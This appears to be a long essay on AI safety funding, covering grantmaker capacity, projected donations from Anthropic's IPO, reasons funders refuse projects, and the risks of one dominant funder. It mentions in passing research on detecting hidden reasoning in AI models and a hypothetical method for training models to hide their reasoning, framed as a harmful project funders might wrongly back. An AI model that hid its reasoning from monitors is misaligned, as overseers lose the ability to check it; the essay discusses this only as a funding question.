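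Founders are the hardest to count, because funders see only those who apply. Project Tailwind, Coefficient's call for new organisations, offers the best chance to learn more. Coefficient could publish how many serious pitches it received, how many it would have funded with unlimited staff time, and how many it did fund. If the first two numbers were small despite the talent scouts and the large sums on offer, EA Funds would have a much stronger case that founders are in shortest supply. If Coefficient funded far fewer pitches than it would have with unlimited staff time, that would support Muehlhauser's view that the shortage is of grantmakers.

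We couldn't learn much about Parikh's view from any of these records. To test it, someone would have to find out who first recognised the projects that later proved most valuable, and whether other grantmakers had already turned them down, which might take ten years.

### The money from AI companies

Everyone in this debate expects more money. In May 2026 Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, added up what the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and employees might give away. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* puts her total at about $370 billion. If donors spend 10% of it each year, all causes together would receive about $37 billion annually. Ransohoff thought the annual figure could approach $100 billion if the companies doubled in value and donors spent faster.

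Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, compared this to four or five Gates Foundations in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). But he also said he had "basically no idea" how much of the money Coefficient would handle.

The 10% is the weakest assumption. A participant in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* pointed out that even wealthy people gave only about 1% to 1.5% a year during earlier booms, and thought the estimate could be far too high or far too low. American private foundations generally have to pay out about 5%. The share that goes to AI safety matters just as much, so the table uses two invented shares.

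| Donors spend each year | Total for all causes | AI safety gets 5% | AI safety gets 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $3.7bn | $185m | $740m |
| 5% | $18.5bn | $925m | $3.7bn |
| 10% | $37bn | $1.85bn | $7.4bn |

The new money could therefore increase current AI safety funding by a tenth, or multiply it by five. Only the larger amounts would be too much for today's grantmakers to handle.

Part of the wealth became easier to sell in November. Anthropic's shares began trading on the 19th, which put it ahead of OpenAI, as Palazzolo noted in *Will Anthropic’s IPO Lead To An Exodus of Anthropic Employees?*. Anthropic (2026) reports that the final offering was 1.127 billion shares at $83, or about $93.5 billion, and that existing shareholders sold only 23.6 million of these, for about $2 billion. Nearly all the money therefore went to the company rather than to people who might donate it.

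*'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) describes three separate sources of future gifts. The values below use the 23 November closing price of $87.64 a share.

| Source | Approximate value | When the money could move |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, which the company owns | $74bn | No timetable yet |
| Shares pledged by employees, plus the company's match | $70bn | Mostly from spring 2027 |
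| The seven co-founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $118bn | Partly from about May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

The founders' pledges aren't legally binding, and their timing, amounts and recipients aren't settled. Employees have a strong incentive to give, because Anthropic adds three shares for each share pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each pledged by newer staff. But once the shares are in a donor-advised fund, an account that gives the donor an immediate tax deduction, no rule sets a deadline for the money to reach a charity. Fortune (2026) reported that Americans hold more than $300 billion in these accounts and pay out around a quarter of it a year. At that rate, ignoring investment growth, half of a gift made next May would still be in the account in late 2029.

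Early signs of the donors' priorities are mixed. Anthropic has given $40 million this year to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. It has also promised $50 million to nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first $500,000 went to groups such as a food bank and a winter shelter. One co-founder plans to give to a savings programme for American children, according to comments by the Treasury Secretary reported in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026).

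A few dozen AI-safety grantmakers are already struggling to handle less than $2 billion. Some writers still think the money will be easy enough to spend, and *The third wave of philanthropy needs a new marketplace* points out that American giving grew by $30 billion last year without any special effort. But universities and hospitals can always spend more on buildings, so growth in philanthropy as a whole is weak evidence that AI safety could absorb more money.

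The listing may ease the shortage of founders too. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly hold $232 billion in shares (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That averages almost $44 million each, though individual holdings must vary enormously. Someone with a small fraction of that could leave and work on their own project for years without asking a grantmaker for a salary. Coefficient already thinks many employees of the leading AI companies could do more good this way.

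### Spending before the money comes

Coefficient and EA Funds both want to spend more now so that organisations will be ready to use the new money. A group needs time to hire, train and plan, and more money can shorten this only a little. Suppose a new group starts with five people and can double in size each year. Ten groups started in 2027 could employ 200 people by 2029, while ten groups started in 2029 would employ only 50 that year. For this reason, Ransohoff thinks the next 12 to 18 months matter most.

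Coefficient has already acted on this argument outside AI. In July it raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell's recommended charities from $175 million to $1 billion, partly to create projects that later donors could expand. It called the increase a one-off surge and a bet, since the later money might never come. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, is making a similar bet. Its recipients need mobile phones, so it has spent part of this year building a supply chain for many more phones.

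If the money doesn't come, the field could repeat what happened after FTX collapsed, when founders who had given up safe jobs had to compete for much less money. One person who remembered it guessed that perhaps hundreds of people had made sacrifices they later regretted. Anthropic is a real business with audited accounts, so a collapse through fraud is much less likely. But a large fall in its share price is quite possible, and it would hit the company's fund, employees and founders at once. TNW points out that the budget for checking AI companies' work would then shrink along with the companies' value. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told Pollard that effective altruists have learned not to rely too heavily on one funder. Thousands of Anthropic donors would be better than one, but they would all depend on the same share price.

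Whether the bet is worth making depends on how useful the new groups would be without the wave. Suppose a funder can spend $1 million on something worth ten points, or on a new group whose own work is worth six. If the wave comes, the group will also let later donors do 20 more points of good. The new group is then the better choice if the chance of a wave is above 20%. Suppose also that five points are lost if the wave doesn't come, because people have left jobs they can't return to. The chance must then be at least 36%, or at least 52% if the group's own work is worth only two points.

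Funders can help new groups by giving them 18 months of money instead of 12. A founder who gets 12 months of money today will run out in December 2027, only weeks after the last restrictions on the Anthropic founders' shares are due to end. With 18 months, she would have until June 2028 to find out whether those donors are giving.

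## How can a shortage of money be told from a disagreement about what to fund?

In May 2026 the writer Scott Alexander questioned Luke Muehlhauser's recent argument that money was sitting unspent because Coefficient Giving couldn't hire enough grantmakers. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) uses part-time evaluators, sometimes including Alexander, who take a month or two to move millions of dollars to groups that seem good and short of money. Alexander reasoned that if this works, the job is easy and Coefficient should be able to fill it. If the job is too hard for part-timers, SFF does more harm than good and should stop. He couldn't see how SFF could be doing good while Coefficient begged for grantmakers and good organisations still lacked money.

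He named five groups that he thought could each use another $10 million: Palisade, Apollo Research and METR, which study dangerous behaviour in AI models, and MATS and Tarbell, which run fellowships. The $50 million total is about 5% of what Coefficient expects to commit to AI safety this year. Julia Wise, another reader, pointed out that Coefficient had already funded almost all of them, most within the past year. So the argument was mostly about whether each group should get another $10 million, rather than about the quality of its work.

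Muehlhauser, posting as lukeprog, declined to discuss the five by name. He gave four reasons why a group Coefficient likes can still have a budget gap.

| Muehlhauser's reason | What is scarce |
|---|---|
| The group wants more of its income to come from other funders | Money from anyone except Coefficient |
| It could do some good with more money, but not enough to clear Coefficient's bar | Nothing, if Coefficient has judged it correctly |
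| It found new uses for money after its last grant, and Coefficient can't recheck every group every few months | Staff time |
| It is waiting in the queue for a renewal or a larger grant | Staff time |

He added that Alexander's information might be out of date, since a group could have won a huge grant that few people had heard about. Only the top row describes a shortage of money, and Coefficient can't end that shortage by giving more.

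Muehlhauser didn't know many of the grantees in SFF's latest round. He guessed that many of the others were groups that Coefficient already funds but that still had funding gaps for the reasons above. He knew things about some grantees that made him pessimistic, and he wondered whether evaluators with more time would have made the same grants.

That doesn't make SFF harmful. Suppose an evaluator makes ten grants of $1 million, of which seven do 3 points of good each and three do nothing. Somebody with better information would have put the $3 million that did nothing into projects like the other seven, for 30 points instead of 21. The better information would be valuable, but the evaluator is still worth having. It would do net harm only if the three bad grants together caused more than 21 points of damage.

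Muehlhauser also said that his new staff would spend most of their time on strategy and on recruiting founders, whereas SFF's evaluators, as far as he knew, only respond to applications. This explains why good part-time evaluators don't solve his whole problem, but it doesn't account for the half of his table that lists existing groups waiting for the kind of review SFF's evaluators do. One reader noted that other fields routinely use part-time outside reviewers to clear such backlogs. Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient's main donor, has since done something close to this by paying for almost half of SFF's 2026 main round.

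A reader called Larks made the easier suggestion that Coefficient tell SFF which of the four reasons applied to each group. An SFF evaluator who knew that a group was still waiting in Coefficient's queue might fund it at once, but would hesitate if Coefficient had looked closely and rejected it.

### Six polite refusals

If the researcher who wants to detect hidden reasoning in AI models applies to six funders and all six turn her down, each could have a different reason.

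| Reason | What she sees | What more money would change | What would reveal the reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| No money | A refusal, or an application on hold | The funder says yes | A ranked list with her project next in line |
| No time to look | Silence, or a refusal without any questions | Nothing, unless it pays for more reviewers | Hours spent on her application |
| Outside scope | A quick refusal, perhaps with a referral | Nothing, unless it comes from a donor with wider interests | Published rules, or refusals of every similar project |
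| Below the bar | A refusal, perhaps after an interview | Nothing, unless the funder lowers its bar | Her score and the lowest score that won |
| Thought harmful | A refusal, usually a vague one | Nothing, and money from elsewhere would alarm the funder | An objection that remains when somebody else offers to pay |
| Left to another funder | A smaller grant, or advice to apply elsewhere | Little, while each funder expects the other to pay | The funder's answer if the other one dropped out |

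More money directly helps her in only one row. Muehlhauser wrote in late 2024 that people can't tell from a refusal why Coefficient turned a project down, and that most of the guesses he had seen were wrong. Very often, he said, Coefficient thought the project was good but wasn't the right funder for it, or had other priorities that quarter.

If a funder rejects a project only because it is short of money, it would have funded that project in a normal year. This is easy to confuse with a project being below the bar, since in both cases the funder liked other projects more. Suppose a fund's usual bar is 1.5 points of good per $1,000, but this quarter it runs out of money after funding everything above 2 points. It turns down a project worth 1.8 points because of the shortage, but would have turned down a project worth 1.2 points anyway. Doubling the fund's budget should get only the first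 project funded.

In 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund was unsure how much income to expect, so it put on hold roughly the lowest 40% of the grants that were above its bar. Its reviewers had already judged these projects worth funding, so the obstacle was clearly a shortage of money. But applicants couldn't always tell. In the comments on *Long Term Future Fund April 2023 grant recommendations*, one person who had applied at the end of April reported receiving no notice of a hold or rejection, and no reply to two emails sent over four months. The fund apologised and said it had missed the emails.

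Most other evidence is much weaker than that hold. *Alignment grantmaking is funding limited right now*, a post from the same year, reported that grantmakers who had long been short of good projects were suddenly short of money. The post was probably right, but it relied mostly on word of mouth, including a report that Lightspeed Grants had received far more applications than it could fund.

Even a patient applicant may not be able to tell that funders had no time to look at a proposal. *An Opinionated Review of Many AI Safety Funders (with recommendations)* complains that Manifund doesn't make clear to applicants that nobody with a budget may ever evaluate them. Many of the regrantors the reviewer considers Manifund's best seemed inactive. An unread proposal can therefore stay public for weeks and look like one that every donor has read and disliked.

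A funder's scope depends on more than a project's subject. Another reader of Muehlhauser's post, Jay K, listed limits that apply even to a rich funder with strong applicants, such as caps on overheads, the funder's charitable purpose and the risk to its reputation. Legal and administrative costs also rise roughly with the number of grants, whatever their size. If each grant costs $2,000 to process, that is 40% of a $5,000 grant but 1% of a $200,000 one. A funder could reject a small project because of this cost alone, even if it thought the project was excellent.

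### Three rounds that funded about 6%

Three recent open rounds had almost the same low acceptance rate for quite different reasons, although people often treat a low rate as a sign that money is short.

| Round | Applications | Grants | Rate | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grantmaking.ai, 2026 | 581 | 33 | 5.7% | Fixed at $1m, all spent |
| Coefficient's careers call, 2026 | 474 | 28 | 5.9% | Raised from about $5m to $13.1m |
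| ACX Grants, 2025 | 654 | 42 | 6.4% | Too small for some good ideas |

In Astral Codex Ten's *ACX Grants Results 2025* (2025), Alexander told the 612 unsuccessful applicants to his own grant programme that many of them had great ideas. He said the programme had rejected some good ideas because it couldn't evaluate them deeply enough, had a complicated conflict of interest or didn't have the money, and others because they didn't match his approach to grantmaking. This is unusually frank, but he didn't say how many applicants were rejected for each reason, so a donor couldn't work out what another $1 million would have funded.

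Coefficient's careers call sought organisations that help people into high-impact work, in AI safety or elsewhere. According to Coefficient Giving's *Reflecting on our Recent Effective Careers RFP* (2026), 111 applicants reached a closer second review, and other Coefficient funds expect to support up to 16 groups beyond the 28 supported through the call. Coefficient spent more than two and a half times its original estimate because of the number and quality of the applications. When a funder spends that far above its estimate, a lack of money probably explains few of its refusals.

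Grantmaking.ai's round had a fixed budget. *$1M AI x-risk grant round is live on grantmaking.ai* (Brooks, 2026) offered $5,000 to $50,000 to people and projects working to reduce existential risk from AI. Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* (2026) names three reviewers: Gavin Leech, co-founder of the research group Arb; Ryan Kidd, who runs MATS; and Marcus Abramovitch, a trader and donor. While applications were open, someone answering questions about the round told a prospective applicant that there seemed to be too much funding around and too few great applicants.

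Manifund's report on one grant round suggests that a lack of money explains some of the refusals. The organisers screened out 143 applications and reviewers endorsed 91, but the round made only 33 grants, so at least 58 endorsed projects got nothing. Funding those 58 at the round's average grant of $30,303 would have cost another $1.76 million. They make up about a tenth of the 548 refusals.

A second $1 million could have gone entirely to projects that a reviewer had already endorsed, but up to 490 applicants might still have received nothing even if money had been unlimited and the standard unchanged. Some of those 490 may have missed out because the reviewers had too little time. They had about a month for the 438 applications that passed screening. Fifteen minutes on each would have taken 110 hours, or nearly a full working week for each of the three reviewers if they divided the applications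 without overlap.

A reviewer might also endorse a project as promising but prefer to keep the last $30,000 for something better. Some of the 58 projects have probably found funding since, because Lightcone Commons imports Grantmaking.ai's applications.

The organisers had hoped to give away around $1 million a month if the first round went well. In a retrospective on 14 August they said they had many ideas but needed time to settle their plans, and by November they hadn't announced a second round. Until they do, the endorsed projects that still lack money are about the closest thing the field has to a public list of small gaps that money alone would fill.

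### What Good Ventures stopped funding

In late 2024, Todd listed several kinds of work that Good Ventures, the foundation behind most of Coefficient's giving, had recently stopped supporting. They included programmes for high-school students and many Republican-leaning think tanks, such as the Foundation for American Innovation. Todd also listed what he called "post-alignment" causes, such as whether AI systems might be sentient and how to regulate explosive economic growth, and the rationality community, a loose network of people who study how to reason better, which includes the forum LessWrong and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He guessed that many of the groups Good Ventures wouldn't or couldn't fully fund had access to only about a quarter of the field's philanthropic money.

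He also listed funding gaps that didn't come from Good Ventures changing its mind. Foundations can't give to political campaigns. Many think tanks outside the United States didn't want to appear influenced by an American organisation. Coefficient was probably giving too little to technical groups such as FAR.AI, partly because it had struggled to hire people to assess them. It had also judged some work to be below its bar. To an applicant, all of these could look like one large funder refusing to fund them, but a bigger budget at Good Ventures wouldn't have helped in any of these cases except perhaps the last.

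Good Ventures' limits don't apply to all of Moskovitz's giving. Lightcone, which runs LessWrong, was on Todd's list, yet Moskovitz later joined Lightcone's new grant round as a funder. A donor can evidently decline to fund an organisation and still find its grantmaking useful.

Conservative AI policy is the hardest case to interpret. Muehlhauser confirmed in late 2024 that Good Ventures didn't consider itself the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre advocacy, though he called the boundaries fuzzy and thought they might shift. But he said other donors advised by Coefficient had millions of dollars for this work, maybe tens of millions. His team had searched for years and found only a few opportunities above its funding bar. He thought the field lacked good conservative projects rather than money.

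A critic in the same discussion thought Good Ventures' position had helped to cause the lack of projects, because people are less likely to start an organisation if they know the biggest donor won't support it, and Coefficient doesn't meet most potential founders. The critic also suspected that Coefficient's estimates were least reliable on subjects where Good Ventures had strong opinions, because the two organisations need to stay on good terms. If so, projects first excluded as "outside scope" could gradually come to be judged "below the bar" without anybody intending it. Muehlhauser replied that Coefficient's staff often disagree with each other about grants, that they had consistently found money for this kind of work, and that Good Ventures did fund groups that deal regularly with Republicans.

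Both explanations are consistent with a funder receiving no proposals. A donor whom conservatives trust could test them by announcing a fund of a definite size, keeping it open for a year or two, and publishing how many proposals arrived and how many were good. If few arrived, Muehlhauser's explanation would be much more plausible. The donor's identity matters because, as Coefficient Giving itself argued in 2025, right-of-centre groups benefit from funders who are recognisably right-of-centre. Money from a donor conservatives distrust might leave a group well funded but less influential.

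Although projects were scarce when Todd wrote, one programme at the Foundation for American Innovation could have used more money to host additional fellows.

### Should donors pay for campaigns to restrict AI?

Funders also disagree about what would reduce the risk. Jaan Tallinn, SFF's original funder, wants measures including speed limits on AI development, certification of data centres, liability laws and off-switches. According to Manifund, the Future of Life Institute runs a programme for online creators that prioritises content about losing control of AI and the industry's "race-to-replace".

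Coefficient has put most of its AI money into training people and producing basic knowledge. Muehlhauser attributed this to uncertainty about how large the risks are, which are worst, when they might arrive and what would help. Someone who is unsure which law to pass can still be fairly confident that governments will need people who understand AI. He also argued that most concrete progress, such as export controls on chips and AI companies' own safety policies, came from dozens of people working for years out of public view.

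He thinks AI companies are creating enormous risks and need substantial legal limits. He also thinks people who expect disaster should say so loudly, because the greatest obstacle at present is a lack of political will. But he doubts that public argument can achieve much on its own while the evidence remains unclear and AI has caused few deaths.

Critics answer that the field has spent most of its money on safety work for a technology that companies will build anyway. They worry that groups that depend on good relations with AI companies and security agencies make compromises that keep the race going. Much of the public is already concerned about AI, and these critics think it makes more sense to organise those people than to fund another study. One critic had heard a few people complain that Coefficient made it harder to campaign publicly for AI safety policies because it feared how such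 campaigns might affect Anthropic. The critic offered this only as an anecdote, and one of Muehlhauser's colleagues collected examples of Coefficient staff and grantees criticising the leading companies.

One grantmaker who had backed a few speculative advocacy projects said that the projects' progress reports rarely showed much success. That is some evidence against such grants, but a handful of small projects isn't enough to settle whether political campaigns are worth funding, and a campaign may fail many times before it changes a law.

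More money wouldn't resolve the disagreement, since each side could fund more of what it already likes. They disagree about whether public pressure comes before good policy or depends on it, and about how much time there is. For example, a donor who expects dangerous AI systems within two years has little reason to fund a five-year training programme.

A sharper disagreement arose at SFF in 2026, when its evaluators recommended some projects that Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that runs its rounds, then declined to process. The company said that it didn't want to work with people who spread messages advocating violence, or to recommend work that would foreseeably inflame and coarsen public discussion of AI. Its chief executive acknowledged confusion, delays and a backlash from some evaluators. The affected applicants had evaluators' support, and there was no obvious shortage of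 money in a round that gave away far more than planned, but someone with the power to stop the grants objected to them.

A refusal of this sort can protect the field from a mistake. One reader of Muehlhauser's post argued that AI grantmakers should take care, citing Coefficient's early grant to OpenAI, which the reader thought looked terrible in hindsight. But the same caution can stop a useful project that merely sounds alarming, and an applicant who gets only a vague refusal can't correct a misunderstanding.

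### Is theory worth paying for now?

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have goals and beliefs or to reason about itself. Todd gave it as his example of work that Coefficient had mostly judged below its funding bar.

The case for theory is that we may learn little from experiments on today's models about systems far more capable than the people who build them. A good mathematical account of goals might apply to both. Theorists can also work on problems before the systems that would cause them exist. The case against theory is that progress is slow and hard to check, and a proof finished in 2035 may come too late. Experiments have also become more informative. Coefficient Giving argued in 2025 that more capable AI had given safety researchers useful new tools, and admitted that it had been slow to act on the view that advances in AI were raising the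 value of technical safety work.

That admission favours experiments, but it also shows that a large funder's grants can lag behind its own views. Coefficient said it was glad that another grantmaker, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, had been funding technical safety independently in the meantime. Theorists hope that smaller funds will support their work in the same way.

ILIAD, a group that wants to raise the scientific standard of basic alignment research, takes applications at any time, including from people outside universities. The Corrigibility Research Fund supports work, some of it theoretical, on AI systems that accept correction. In its first round, it gave $132,000 to eight of more than 100 applicants, an average of about $16,500 each.

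Coefficient's technical safety grants grew by more than $100 million between 2024 and 2025. If theory had fallen just below the funding bar because money was short, some of that increase should have gone to it. If theory got almost nothing, Coefficient rates it much lower than its supporters do, and another $100 million probably wouldn't help either. Somebody could check this by sorting the public grants by subject, although the list is incomplete.

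A theorist whom Coefficient turns down applies next to funds with a thousandth of its budget, where she competes with everyone else it has refused. One large funder's opinion about what to fund thus leads to a shortage of money at several small ones. She can be right that there's no money for her work even though Coefficient has money to spare.

### How outside donors could do two to five times as well

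In 2025, Coefficient Giving claimed that outside donors could do two to five times as much good per dollar as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety grants. It published no calculation but gave four reasons: Good Ventures declines some excellent projects, many groups need a wider mix of funders, new donors can correct Coefficient's blind spots, and the whole field has too little money for the size of the risk.

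The last reason can't produce a multiple, because if every AI safety project is short of money, Good Ventures' marginal grants become more valuable along with everybody else's. Coefficient noted that donors gave $9 billion to $15 billion to limit climate change in 2023, about 20 times what philanthropists gave to AI safety in 2024. If climate giving stayed the same, it would be five to eight times AI safety giving in 2026, which is about $1.85 billion. The gap is a reason to give to AI safety instead of something else, but it doesn't make one AI safety grant better than another.

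Blind spots can't explain much of the multiple either, because Coefficient can't recommend a project it hasn't noticed. They matter more to donors who look for projects themselves. A shortage of staff also can't explain much of it, at least directly, because somebody at Coefficient has usually looked at a project before recommending it.

That leaves scope and the need for several funders. In the table, a marginal Good Ventures grant does 1 point of good per dollar.

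| Why the opportunity is still open | Good done by an outside donor's dollar |
|---|---|
| Good Ventures won't fund it | 1.5 to 3 points, on Todd's estimate |
| The group needs other funders and is worth 1 point per dollar | 1 point |
| The group needs other funders and is worth 1.5 points per dollar | 2 points |
| The group needs other funders and is worth 3 points per dollar | 5 points |

The top row uses Todd's estimate that groups without access to Good Ventures faced a bar 1.5 to 3 times as high in SFF's 2024 round. The other rows assume that a group will accept one dollar from Good Ventures for each dollar it raises elsewhere. If the group's work is worth 1.5 points per dollar, an outside donor's dollar gives it $2 in total, which does 3 points of good. But Good Ventures would otherwise have spent its dollar on a marginal grant worth 1 point, so the donor adds only 2 points.

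A match therefore does no extra good when the group is no better than Good Ventures' marginal grant. It does a lot of extra good when the group is much better and can't take more from Good Ventures. The results for groups worth 1.5 and 3 points happen to reproduce Coefficient's range exactly, but that agreement means little. Todd's estimate was for groups that Good Ventures wouldn't or couldn't fully fund, and a group it refuses to fund can't get a match from it.

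On these figures, limits of scope could explain a multiple of up to about three. A multiple of five would require Coefficient to choose projects well above the usual standard, or very good groups with strict limits on Good Ventures' share. Todd's range is one evaluator's estimate from one round, so the true split could be quite different.

The multiple also cannot be split into, say, 60% from scope and 40% from scarcity, because it requires both. If Good Ventures dropped its limits and every group accepted its money, it would fund the best remaining projects itself. If other donors had plenty of money, they would fund those projects first. In either case the multiple would fall towards one. The shortage is of money from donors other than Good Ventures, as Muehlhauser told Alexander.

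That scarcity has eased. By Manifund's figures, AI safety giving from everyone except Coefficient should rise from about $157 million in 2025 to about $850 million in 2026, although $250 million of this comes from the OpenAI Foundation, which takes no applications. If the new donors have looked for projects in areas Good Ventures leaves out, the multiple should be lower now. If Coefficient repeated its estimate and still got two to five, the new donors would seem to share Good Ventures' limits or to be having trouble finding the projects it leaves out. Donors shouldn't rely on the 2025 multiple until someone has repeated the estimate.

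### Why funders keep their reasons private

Explaining refusals takes time. The Gates Foundation warns in one call for proposals that unsuccessful applicants may get no specific feedback because the timetable is so fast. Explaining each of Grantmaking.ai's 548 refusals for twenty minutes would have taken about 183 hours, more than a month of full-time work. Explanations also attract replies, and a grantmaker who calls a plan weak may spend another hour defending that view.

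Publishing the reasons for a rejection can also hurt the applicant. One grantmaker didn't want to name rejected applicants publicly without asking them, and he sent personal feedback only to the roughly seven he thought it would help most. A funder may have relied on a confidential reference or a former colleague's comment. If a funder announced that it found a researcher's work poor, other funders might reject her without evaluating the work themselves. Grantmaking.ai's team considered hiding reviewers' scores from one another for much the same reason, but decided against it for the first round.

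Funders also have self-interested reasons not to explain why they turned a project down. A foundation may not want to admit that it avoids a subject to protect its reputation. A funder that says it left a project to someone else reveals that it might have funded the project itself.

The Long-Term Future Fund partly addressed this problem in *The grant decision boundary*, which described grants it had narrowly accepted or rejected over six months, with details changed to keep applicants anonymous. One was a six-month stipend for independent research that included detecting deception, which is close to what our hypothetical researcher proposes. The fund told donors that more money would pay for projects of similar or slightly lower quality, so they could use the examples to decide whether to give. The examples show roughly how good a project had to be to get funded, but they don't show how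 many applications nobody had time to read or fell outside the fund's scope.

### A shared code

Funders could add that count by marking each refusal with one of the six reasons in the earlier table. Doing so would take seconds, and each funder could publish only its yearly totals. A fund might report that of 500 refusals, 50 were for lack of money, 200 for lack of time and 250 for other reasons. If the 50 projects needed $100,000 each, a donor could fund them all with $5 million. Hiring reviewers would do more to help the 200 projects refused for lack of time.

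The codes would be more useful if funders also shared them privately, with the applicant's permission, for projects that several of them had refused.

| Funder A's code | Funder B's code | What it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Outside scope | No money | A new donor could fund the project now |
| Below the bar | No money | The funders disagree about its value |
| No time to look | No time to look | Nobody has judged it |
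| Left to another funder | Left to another funder | Each is waiting for the other |
| Thought harmful | No money | They should talk before anyone pays |

The applicant has two refusals in every row, and today she would probably draw the same conclusion from each pair. With the codes, a reader could see that the project in the third row needs an hour of somebody's attention and the one in the fourth needs a phone call. Funders could avoid copying each other by exchanging codes only after both had decided.

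One weakness of these codes is that funders might choose the kindest one. "No money" hurts an applicant less than "below the bar", and it also helps a fund that is trying to raise money. Later grants would show whether this had happened. If a fund says it rejected 50 projects only for lack of money, and its income then doubles, it should fund most of those that still need help. The Long-Term Future Fund set itself a similar test in 2023, when it said that once it finished fundraising, it expected to make several of the grants it had put on hold.

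## Is one dominant funder better than several?

A good project can survive one mistaken refusal if another funder of similar size will consider it. AI safety has no other funder as large as Coefficient, which supplies roughly half to three-fifths of the field's philanthropic money. In July 2026 Jack Lewars, who advises wealthy donors, wrote that for 2027 he would choose two Coefficients of the present size over one twice as big.

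He has an interest in the answer because he runs an advisory firm, Ultra Philanthropy, and manages a global health fund. The fund gives away about $3 million a year, and he thinks it could be a major force at $50 million to $100 million. New donors who give all their donations to Coefficient would need neither the firm nor the fund. He disclosed this and told readers to discount his argument accordingly.

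### The case for a second Coefficient

Lewars thinks a field depends too heavily on one funder if no other funder could become a grantee's main supporter when that one left. AI safety does badly on this test. Coefficient's latest grants to Redwood, Epoch and Kairos come to about $83 million a year, more than SFF recommended for 114 organisations in its whole 2026 main round. Longview or the OpenAI Foundation could afford to take over all three, but doing so would take at least a third of what either expects to give this year.

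Dependence also affects groups that are in no danger of losing their grants. Lewars has sat in strategy meetings where people asked what Coefficient would think of a plan. A group with two possible backers could take its plan to one if the other disliked it.

Lewars also worries about blind spots. One programme officer's judgement can decide whether a group survives, and even excellent officers have biases and too little time. A large funder can ask its staff to argue with each other, but Lewars thinks the same people would correct each other's mistakes better if they worked in separate organisations. And if a scandal or a financial loss hit Coefficient, most of the field would suffer at once. The FTX collapse did great damage even though FTX supplied a fairly small share of the field's funding.

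Lewars's remaining argument concerns grant size. A $100,000 grant to a beginner and a $100 million grant to an institution need different deadlines, checks and tolerance for failure. He says GiveWell tries to handle every size, and that small charities report long delays when they need an answer before their money runs out. He would prefer seed funders to pass their successes to mid-sized funders, which would then pass theirs to a very large one.

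That is a good argument for having funders of different sizes, but a weak one for adding a second funder of Coefficient's size, which would find a $100,000 grant just as awkward to make. Coefficient has already dealt with part of this problem by paying BlueDot to make small grants.

Lewars doubted that any large grantmaker could more than double its giving in a year, and feared that new money would sit unused at Coefficient and GiveWell. But Coefficient's AI-safety commitments should nearly triple in 2026. Across all causes, it is on track to give $2 billion, about twice last year's total, though TNW notes that roughly half of this will go to GiveWell's charities, which requires few extra grantmakers at Coefficient.

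### What one large funder does better

Coefficient has been making AI safety grants since 2015. Lewars accepts that new foundations would make worse grants at first. If a newcomer's grants did 20% less good per dollar than Coefficient's, giving it half of a $1 billion budget would lose as much good as cutting the budget by $100 million.

A second Coefficient would also need staff, and would plainly have to recruit them from Coefficient and its neighbours. Manifund counts 43 people on Coefficient's AI grantmaking teams, and Hazell estimates that there are 30 to 60 AI safety grantmakers worldwide, though the two figures must rest on different definitions of the job. Lewars expects a talent war and suggests looking further afield, for example among the roughly 260,000 aid workers who recently lost their jobs. Many of them could run a grant programme, but probably few could judge whether a method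 for detecting hidden reasoning works.

Cari Tuna sees a single shared grantmaker as a service to other donors. In her interview with Stanford PACS, she said that many wealthy people want to give but are reluctant to build their own foundations and strategies because it feels duplicative. She and Moskovitz had the same problem 15 years ago, and they always meant Coefficient's research to be available to other donors.

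A lone funder also doesn't face the giver's dilemma, because it has no other funder to wait for or mislead about its plans. Two funders who like the same project need one conversation about it. Five funders form ten pairs that might need to talk, and 15 form 105. If two funders don't talk, both may write large cheques for the same need.

The people running a large funder can also have different priorities. Tuna said that for most of her time in philanthropy she cared most about global health, and that she didn't fully share her colleagues' urgency about AI. Coefficient funded AI safety anyway because she trusted them. If the same fortune had been split among several small foundations that each followed a founder's interests, perhaps none of them would have funded such an odd subject in 2015.

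Warren Buffett is the usual example of a donor who put results ahead of having his own foundation. In 2006 he promised most of his giving to the Gates Foundation, which gave it much more money without the overheads of a second foundation. Lewars considers this a cautionary tale because a separate Buffett foundation could have funded work that the Gates Foundation missed. Buffett has since cut the Gates Foundation out of his legacy and, in 2026, out of his mid-year gifts. His change of mind after nearly 20 years is little evidence of whether the original choice was wrong, but it shows that a dominant grantmaker can lose a donor who provides much of its money.

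### The most optimistic funder decides

The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the unilateralist's curse. It arises when several people can each take the same action alone and each makes an honest but imperfect estimate of its value. The action goes ahead if even one of them is too optimistic, so a bad action becomes more likely as the number of people grows.

A group might want to publish a method for training AI models to hide their reasoning, so that other researchers can practise detecting it. Four funders might think the method will mostly help people with bad intentions, while a fifth thinks it will help researchers more and pays for it.

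Under the table's assumptions, each funder has a 10% chance of backing a harmful project and a 50% chance of rejecting a good one, independently of the others. The chance that all five funders avoid the harmful project is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so there is about a 41% chance that at least one funds it. The chance that all five reject the good project is 0.5⁵, or about 3%.

| Independent funders | Harmful project gets money | Good project gets nothing |
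|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 50% |
| 2 | 19% | 25% |
| 3 | 27% | 13% |
| 5 | 41% | 3% |
| 15 | 79% | Under 0.01% |

Adding a second funder helps the most. It gets another 25 out of 100 good projects funded, along with another nine out of 100 harmful ones. Going from five funders to 15 gets only three more good projects funded, along with 38 more harmful ones.

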